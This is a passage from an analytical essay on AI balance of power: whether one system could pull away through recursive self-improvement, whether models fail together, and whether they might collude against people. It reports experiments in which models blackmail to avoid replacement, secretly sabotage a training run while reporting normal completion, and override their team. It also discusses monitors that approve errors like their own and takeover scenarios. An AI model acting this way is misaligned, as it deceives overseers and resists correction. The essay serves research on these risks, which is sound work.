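Developers can also limit who gets a model's full capabilities. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. In their tests of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary defender using a public American model may therefore have a smaller lead over an attacker using Kimi K3 than the scores suggest, or even be behind.

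Computing power is far more concentrated than capability. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones. A few companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, own much of the American computing power, and leading AI developers rent from them or build their own.

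The number of copies of a model a company can run is its inference compute (the computing power it uses to run trained models) divided by what each copy needs. If two models were equally capable and needed the same computing power per copy, a company with 16 times its rival's inference compute could run 16 times as many copies. A model that is cheaper to run can offset some of this advantage. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid about 28 cents a task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, at list prices. But CAISI found that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, depending on the test.

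A small capability gap is also not always good for defenders. AISI regards the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. A shorter lag leaves them less time. But it helps defenders against a rogue system inside the leading company, because other companies' systems would be nearly as capable. A four-month lag can therefore be too short to prepare for criminals and still leave defenders too long without a rival to the leader.

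The record since 2024 is good evidence that, at the recent pace, competitors soon match what a leader has released. It is much weaker evidence for the condition that no system pulls away, which must also hold for unreleased systems and if the pace changes.

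## Whether one AI system could pull away from the rest

Rivals stayed close to the leaders from 2024 to 2026, while people still set the direction of AI research. The usual argument that one system will pull away is about a later stage, when AI systems do most of that research.

### Bostrom's case and Hanson's reply

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one AI system could pull away from the rest by speeding up its own improvement. He modeled the speed at which a system improves as the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point he called the crossover, the system supplies more than everyone else combined, so every gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. In one illustration, people's work alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months, and each doubling makes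 further improvement twice as easy. Once the system reaches the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and after 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom offered this as one of many possible curves and expected physical limits to flatten it eventually.

Whether the leading AI project ends up alone depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it, compared with the project's lead over its rivals. Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which the loser trailed by about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for the first satellite, 1 for the first person in space, 4 for the intercontinental missile, and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else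 began. If it takes decades, several projects would go through it together. If it takes several months or a few years, either outcome is possible, and the gaps between today's AI developers are about that long.

Bostrom granted that followers can copy the leader, but he thought copying might get harder as the gap widens. He compared the follower to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered from the wind only while he stays close behind the leaders. A leading AI system would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

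A leader might still decline to use its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the Soviet Union. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant attributed this partly to caution, arguing that a government would refuse even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI system indifferent to risk might accept. Another participant doubted that the Americans could have won at all, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its factories.

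The economist Robin Hanson made the main objection in 2008, in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected that an AI able to rewrite itself could go from one small laboratory to overwhelming power very quickly. Hanson argued that progress comes from many modest innovations across the economy, which competitors copy by taking products apart or hiring the engineers. He expected a project to grow along with the world rather than pull away from it, because it needs the rest of the economy for tools, materials and ideas.

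Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a rough estimate in the same discussion under Grace's post. If a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it could still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm take everyone else's. He allowed an exception for a sudden change in what things are worth. If AI research capacity quickly became the most valuable resource on earth, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He considered this unlikely, but the leading AI companies of 2026 are far larger than the project in his example and would need a much smaller productivity gain to reach the same share of world output.

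### A simple growth model

Much of this disagreement fits into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

Here *A* is a project's ability to do AI research, *k* sets the overall pace, and *b* determines how a project's current ability affects its progress. When *b* is 0, every project's ability grows at a constant percentage rate. When *b* is negative, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than ability, and progress slows. When *b* is positive, progress speeds up as ability grows.

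Suppose one project starts at 1.25 and its rival at 1, with *k* equal to 1. If *b* is 0, the leader stays 1.25 times as capable forever. If *b* is −0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.04 by *t* = 10. If *b* is 1, a project that starts at *A*₀ follows the curve *A*₀/(1 − *A*₀*t*), and the ratio is (1 − *t*)/(0.8 − *t*). The ratio is 3 at *t* = 0.7 and 21 at *t* = 0.79, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches 0.8. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation must break down before then. The balance of power depends on how large the ratio gets before that happens.

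The follower always reaches the leader's current level 0.2 units of time later. As with a lag in months, the same delay means a larger ratio between their levels when progress is faster.

Letting the follower copy the leader adds Hanson's leaks to the model. Suppose the follower closes the gap at a rate of 2, so that if the leader stood still, the follower would make up about 2 percent of the remaining gap in every hundredth of a unit of time.

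| Time | Ratio without copying | Ratio with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.38 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 0.79 | 21 | 3.6 |

Copying narrows the ratio only while it is faster than the follower's own growth, which passes 2 at about *t* = 0.38. After that, the leader pulls away. So when *b* is positive, leaks at a steady rate delay this but do not prevent it. Copying would have to speed up along with research to keep the two together, which might happen if followers used AI to copy.

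A limited supply of chips could stop the runaway more firmly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider an extreme case in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is the computing power used for training and *A* is here the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, so a company with 100 units of compute would gain nothing by raising *A* from 100 to 1,000. Once two rivals have both reached this limit, the one with twice the compute is four times as capable, and better algorithms cannot close the gap.

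Waiting for experiments could have a similar effect. If half of a research project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for test runs, AI that thinks infinitely fast would only double the pace. A shortage of electricity would limit both experiments and training. These limits lower *b* as the leader advances, so the leader might pull ahead for a while and then slow down, giving others time to catch up.

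### Does a head start grow or shrink?

Kokotajlo has argued both sides of this question. In 2019 he accepted Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead.

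The comparison is a little too simple, since an army sent back 30 years would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that nobody there could make. But Kokotajlo's account of how a project could get so far ahead answers part of Hanson's objection. In his account, each project can use everything public plus its own secrets, so the leader needs only the most secrets and does not have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Those secrets also help it discover more. He saw no reason for spying to become 10 to 100 times faster as well, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

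A few months later, Kokotajlo found an important flaw in the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from public research, that research speeds up its rivals too. When 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, its lead in ideas grows slightly while its lead in time shrinks sharply. He concluded that a distributed takeoff, in which many projects share the progress, makes a decisive advantage unlikely.

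Kokotajlo may have conceded too much. When one reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "Maybe." In the example with *b* = 1, the follower is never more than 0.2 units of time behind, yet ends up hopelessly outmatched. His correction applies fully only if most research is public. He thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Much of what leading developers know is already private. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues complain that developers have mostly not published how performance scales in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

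Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major world power might pull ahead far enough to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company's own AI systems taking over the company, and the company then taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than war.

### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether *b* is positive. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them explain in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for full automation. The group instead asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Full automation would not be enough to ensure this, because the difficulty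 of finding new ideas may grow faster than the automated researchers improve.

Their calculation starts with a new model whose one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research *x* percent more productive. They assume that algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a given ability) rises in the long run by the same percentage, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch's data, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The first point therefore leads to another full point only if *x* is at least about 15.

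Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives an estimated increase of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, each point of progress leads to about 0.6 of another point, which leads to about 0.35 more, and so on, so AI does speed up progress, but the added gain shrinks with each round.

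The gap between the 9 percent estimate and the 15 percent threshold is not a safe margin. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also cite a newer estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if nothing else changed. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the benefit was rising. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 percent. Other corrections would widen the gap. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 percent a point. Labor is also only one input to research, so making researchers four times as productive would less than quadruple output. Cunningham and colleagues call the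 calibration very rough, and METR writes in its note on it that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

Most of the laboratories' own published measures show a steep rise. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of its coding tool. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that in April its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

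These figures are much better evidence that AI has changed how the companies work than that it has changed how fast AI improves. More lines of code do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and AI may simply write longer programs. OpenAI did not give the share it started from, so the share could still be small after a 100-fold rise. The companies also sell the products they are measuring. However, they know their own research better than outsiders do, and Anthropic did not present the trend as simply good news. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

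Evidence from a more controlled test is weaker. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. Six AI models each started from the March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000, but AI agents have so far made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates, with uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work for each additional 1 percent speedup. Experts had already improved the starting program many times, so the easy gains were gone, but the same is true of a laboratory's own training program.

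Progress may also become much faster in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A company could then be years ahead in software while its robots were no better than anyone else's. That would still endanger a balance of power, since much of the work of attacking computer systems is also programming that a machine can check. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between model providers could lead to large gaps in power.

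### Could one country or company outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson applies the same mathematics to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes that AI and robots can do all work, so a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Each economy then follows the *b* = 1 curve. A country that started larger would grow faster, and could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the piece speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

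Trade is the first obstacle to one country pulling away from the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would do economic damage, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country whose economy doubled every year would soon recover the loss.

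Davidson takes copying more seriously, much as Hanson did. The leader would have plenty of AI labor, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are abroad, so its companies would make the most money by sending their AI to work there. German factories, for example, would build new robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next ones. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, which would mean blocking its own companies' most profitable sales. He thinks a bloc might do this against authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do it after seizing power at home.

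A comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, disputes how much would leak. It argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human would hold the important secrets, so no one could defect or spy. This is plausible for secrets inside a data center, but a buyer can still take apart a robot or a chip to learn how it works.

Overtaking the rest of the world would be harder for a single company. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake it in nine months, the company's machinery would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He estimated that machinery would at first take about a year to double, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion when its monopoly ended.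 He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible if AI software improved enormously first. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening throughout this period.

### One order by agreement

A singleton could also form because rivals join together. War destroys resources, so both sides can do better by settling. Suppose one bloc has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. The two sides' expected shares would be 48 and 32 percent of today's total. Both would be better off dividing the resources 60 to 40 without fighting.

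Such a bargain is harder to keep than to make, because the side that grows faster will later want to renegotiate it. To prevent this, the two sides could create an institution that neither can dissolve, with its own inspectors and the power to stop any project. That institution would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, at least for AI. Two AI systems might go further and build a common successor that pursued an agreed mixture of their goals. Each would have to be sure what the successor would do, but nobody can yet reliably determine a trained model's goals from its parameters.

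Treaties between states can leave power divided. In a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed "AI 2040," a plan he wrote with others in which the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race. Two governments remain separate powers if they can see each other's work and can still withdraw. But a treaty that binds everyone else could result from one project's lead. In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo imagined a project that was able to take over but instead helped the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects.

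Critics said that projects that had fallen behind would pool their research to catch up with the leader. Kokotajlo replied that a successful coalition "can be thought of as just another project." If the coalition won, there would still be one dominant group, though with more members.

### What would keep several powers in place

Whether the other systems can defend themselves before the leader strikes matters more than how far behind they are. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems that develop equally fast, one starting later. The first prevails if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second's delay plus the time the second needs to prepare a defense. If an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defense takes four, and the second system starts seven days late, the attacker wins by a day, even though a defense takes less than half as long to prepare.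 The speed of development doesn't change the outcome, because it affects both sides equally.

In one model, the leader nearly always wins if it is months ahead and attacks and defenses take days. The model assumes that each side acts once, that any unprepared defender loses completely, and that the two sides cannot bargain. Defenses built before any such system existed would change the result, and so would a leader's uncertainty about whether its attack would work. Other states might also sabotage a project that was pulling ahead, or threaten to.

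People might refuse to join a bloc that could outgrow everyone else, for fear that a smaller bloc would later do the same to them. Davidson describes 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. He doubts that this fear would restrain blocs united by an ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

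Davidson worries that a leader might also make its advantage permanent by taking resources that no one owns before the technology stops improving and followers catch up. Most of these resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the solar system would keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology. Davidson leaves open whether it could claim more than its share of output, which would depend on how much an early start matters in space.

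## Whether AI systems would go wrong together

Equally powerful AI systems are little use as checks on one another if the same flaw has made all of them misaligned. *Correlated misalignment* means that many systems are misaligned at once because of something they share, such as data or training methods. Amodei raised the possibility in a few sentences, but the argument behind it goes back to at least 2020.

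### Hubinger's argument

That year Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the first very advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another, especially in whether they were aligned. His first reason was economic. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained one could run many copies. The developer would adapt those copies to new jobs by *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training, instead of training a new system from scratch. Most other organizations would find it far cheaper to buy or license the system than to train their own.

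Some actors would still want to train their own AI, such as a government unwilling to depend on another country's. But a failed training run would be so expensive that a cautious competitor would copy whatever had already worked. Developers would also use their first advanced system to help build the next one, so a hidden flaw could pass to its successors. Hubinger expected more reckless developers to appear only later, when the best systems would already be far more capable than anything they could build.

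He concluded that aligned and misaligned systems were unlikely to exist at the same time. If he is right, a balance of power among AI systems would be almost useless as a safeguard, because either there would be no rogue systems or there would be no reliable system to stop them. The outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

His forecast has held up fairly well for buyers, most of whom pay for a model that someone else trained. But more developers have paid to train their own base models than one might expect from his argument about cost. How much protection this gives depends on how different those models are.

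A reader commenting on Hubinger's post agreed that developers would use similar learning algorithms, but expected them to fine-tune their systems on very different data, and thought alignment depended heavily on that fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly selects which one it does, so fine-tuning a system to prepare tax returns would not remove a hidden goal.

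Experiments since then support the reader, at least for today's models. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned far outside programming (described in Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*). So narrow further training can make two descendants of one base model differ greatly in alignment. These experiments don't settle what would happen with a system that had a stable goal of its own and was trying to keep it.

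Another reader asked whether competitors might copy a system's abilities but skimp on aligning it. Hubinger thought that every developer would want an aligned system and would find it easiest to copy the leader's method. If he is wrong, there would be a mix of aligned and misaligned systems, which is the situation a balance of power is supposed to handle.

History has examples of rivals settling on similar designs and of developers deliberately pursuing different ones. By the Second World War, rival air forces were all flying metal monoplanes with powerful propeller engines, although none of them wanted to help the others. But the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs at once because nobody was sure which design would work. AI developers could also build different kinds of systems if they feared a common flaw enough to accept the extra expense.

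### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their wrong answers are a better guide to how alike they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both had missed. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

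Some of the gap between the models and random choice has nothing to do with AI. People who write exams pick wrong answers that look right, so even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Buyers who choose two suppliers for variety may get less of it than they think.

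Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with ability by a different method. They started from a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest form of κ, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions by chance. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made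 more similar mistakes.

Both groups studied models from early 2025 or before, almost entirely on multiple-choice questions. A wrong answer about chemistry reflects a lack of knowledge, so it is weak evidence about what a system is trying to do. The results are more relevant to whether one AI system would notice what another was doing.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One model from the Chinese Qwen family marked a much smaller Qwen model as correct 71 percent of the time and a more accurate Llama model from Meta as correct 67 percent of the time. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A monitor with the same blind spots as the system it watches would tend to approve that system's errors.

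Adding more monitors may not help much either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent (0.75 to the 20th power) expected if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible screener would reject, so the gap overstates the shared error. But the firms' choices were clearly not independent, and the judgments of 20 AI monitors checking a bank for fraud might not be either.

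### What the systems have in common

Pretraining data is the most obvious shared cause of failure. Developers train base models on much of the same text from public websites and books. If something in that text gives models a bad habit, nearly every model could learn it.

Architecture, the basic design of the network, seems to matter less. Nearly all leading models are transformers. On the larger leaderboard, where Kim and colleagues could identify the designs, sharing a design raised agreement on errors by about 8 points, a modest amount compared with the 29-point gap between actual agreement and chance. Goel and colleagues did a preliminary check on models with a different design, Mamba, and concluded that switching to it might not be enough to make errors more varied.

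After building a base model, developers train it to follow instructions and reward the kinds of answers they want. This training could make AI systems more or less likely to go wrong together. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models that had gone through instruction training, which gives some support to Amodei's worry about common methods. But this stage also shapes a model's character, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents that differ on how their models should behave.

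A common base model has the largest visible effect. On the smaller leaderboard, when two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average pair. One of the two appears to be an extension of the other that can also handle images. This matters because Amodei expects all the AI systems in use to descend from only a few base models.

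### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also become more alike by learning from one another's output. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a strange case of this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but after fine-tuning it names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before.

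Cloud's group concluded that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through lists of numbers only if both start from the same base model. If so, a flaw could spread unnoticed among one company's models but not to a rival's. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a later experiment that fits this pattern. A teacher model that had learned to count letters in words answered ordinary, unrelated requests, and students were trained on its answers. A student from the same base improved at letter counting from about 27 to 60 percent in one version of the test. A student from a different base scored 9.5 percent, and a comparison student whose teacher had no such skill scored 9.3.

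But the restriction has exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used families of small open models to vary one shared feature at a time. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students.

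| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to each model. Numbers that make one model favor cats therefore have only a weak effect on another.

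Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is even within one model. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues dispute that the effect depends on LoRA, because they found that full fine-tuning also produces it when given far more data. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, full fine-tuning produced a student that named cats 3 percent of the time, against 87 percent for the smallest add-on. Tang and colleagues also got the effect with full fine-tuning, in a very small model.

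Ordinary prose carries traits more easily than numbers do. In an experiment by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues review, a teacher model with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. The researchers deleted every answer in which they found a sign of the preference, but student models built on a different base model still picked it up. Later checks suggested that the remaining text kept faint traces that people and models can often detect. Distillation could pass on some of a rival model's habits in the same way, without any hidden code.

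These experiments are mostly about favorite animals, and many used models far smaller than frontier models. They are good evidence that filtering text does not reliably remove a trait, but much weaker evidence that a hidden wish for power would spread from one company's models to another's.

### Different developers' models in the same scenario

The blackmail test that Amodei cited is more relevant to whether AI systems would go wrong together. Aengus Lynch and colleagues ran it in 2025 with models from several developers. Each model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person who made that decision was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 slightly less.

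Models from five companies apparently responded to the same pressure in the same bad way. But the researchers had built the scenario to leave only two real options, blackmail or replacement. Similar behavior in such a constrained scenario may show little about how alike the models are elsewhere.

The results have since diverged. In an independent 2026 rerun of the blackmail scenario on 22 models, the newest Claude and GPT models blackmailed in at most 1 percent of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95 percent. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original tests, so most likely some companies trained the behavior out and others did not. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the scenario as a test. If the difference does come from training, models from different companies can come to differ on a flaw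 once it is public, but that does not show they would differ on flaws no one has found.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers in a new scenario, with 20 runs each. The model worked as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team was about to train another model in a way the agent had opposed, because it might take away that model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead had overruled the agent and limited its right to post.

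Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it put a file of zeros where the training program expected the approved data, so that the run seemed to succeed but did nothing, and then reported a normal completion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs combined.

That is a large difference on the behavior that would matter most in a rogue system, and it helps the case for a balance, since a monitor from another developer might well have reported what Gemini did. But all 12 models sometimes did something milder, which was to interfere without permission and tell the team about it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 10, DeepSeek V4 in 8 and GPT-5.5 in 7. Models from six companies therefore shared some tendency to override people on behalf of another AI.

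Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They developed the scenario by adjusting it against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found a version that would lead it to misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

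### Shared flaws and shared goals

Even if many systems had the same flaw, they would not necessarily want the same thing. If a Claude model and a Gemini model both blackmailed people to avoid being replaced, neither would gain anything from the other's success. The same is true of copies that each aim for their own survival.

Hubinger expected misaligned systems to have similar goals, not just a shared flaw. He thought that when training fails to give a system the intended goal, it tends to produce a *proxy*, a simpler goal that worked about as well during training. For example, a system meant to help customers might end up pursuing high ratings from them. In his view, the same kind of training would favor the same simple proxies. One reader thought the goals would be closer to random, and so would differ between systems. Another pointed out that people are also built very much alike and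 still often fail to cooperate.

Evidence from today's models cannot settle whether misaligned systems would share goals or have different ones, because nobody has found a stable, unintended goal that several developers' models pursue across many situations. The difference matters a great deal for a balance of power, since misaligned systems with different goals might still obstruct one another, though not for people's benefit.

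### Ten systems

The chance that many AI systems are misaligned at once depends on the source of the risk as well as its size. Suppose there are ten AI systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, and the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

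Now suppose that half of each system's risk comes from a shared cause, which misaligns all ten systems 5 percent of the time. In the other 95 percent of cases, each system has about a 5.3 percent chance of becoming misaligned independently, so its total risk is still 10 percent. The chance that at least one system is misaligned falls to about 45 percent, and the chance that all ten are misaligned rises to 5 percent.

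| | Independent risks | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned | 65% | 45% |
| Six or more misaligned | 0.015% | 5% |
| All ten misaligned | one in ten billion | 5% |

On average one system in ten is misaligned in both columns, so auditing a single system could not show which column applies. Supporters of the balance who picture one rogue system facing nine loyal ones are assuming that the risks are mostly independent. The 5 percent chance of a shared cause is an invented figure, and no one can yet estimate the real one. But even a shared cause that occurred one time in a thousand would account for most of the cases in which a majority of the systems were misaligned.

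Diversity therefore lowers the risk that every system fails and raises the risk that at least one does. Whether it makes people safer overall depends on how often a partial failure ends in catastrophe. If that probability is *c*, and a failure of all ten always ends in catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.65*c* with independent systems and 0.05 + 0.40*c* with the shared cause. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.2, so diversity makes people safer if the loyal systems contain more than about four in five partial failures. If they contain fewer, people would be better off with ten systems that share a cause of failure.

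How systems are made diverse also matters. Developers could build systems with unfamiliar methods, or governments could encourage new companies to enter the field, but some of those methods and companies would be worse than the ones they replaced. If making the systems independent raised each one's chance of misalignment from 10 to 15 percent, at least one would be misaligned about 80 percent of the time. Diversity would then be worthwhile only if *c* were below about 0.12.

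## Whether AI systems would collude against people

Even AI systems that share no flaws could fail to check one another, because two systems with different goals might each gain more from a deal with the other than from serving people. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the boldest version of this claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent," he writes, even if people think they are playing the agents off against each other.

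In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker with paperclips. Even if the designer could not work out what the checker wants, it could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. A checker that could verify the commitment would have good reason to accept. He adds that human-level minds could not verify it, so his claim is about systems far more capable than today's.

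### How programs can cooperate by reading each other's code

The theory behind the claim starts from a puzzle called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have each seen the other break its owner's rules, and each must decide whether to report the other without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B keeps quiet | B reports A |
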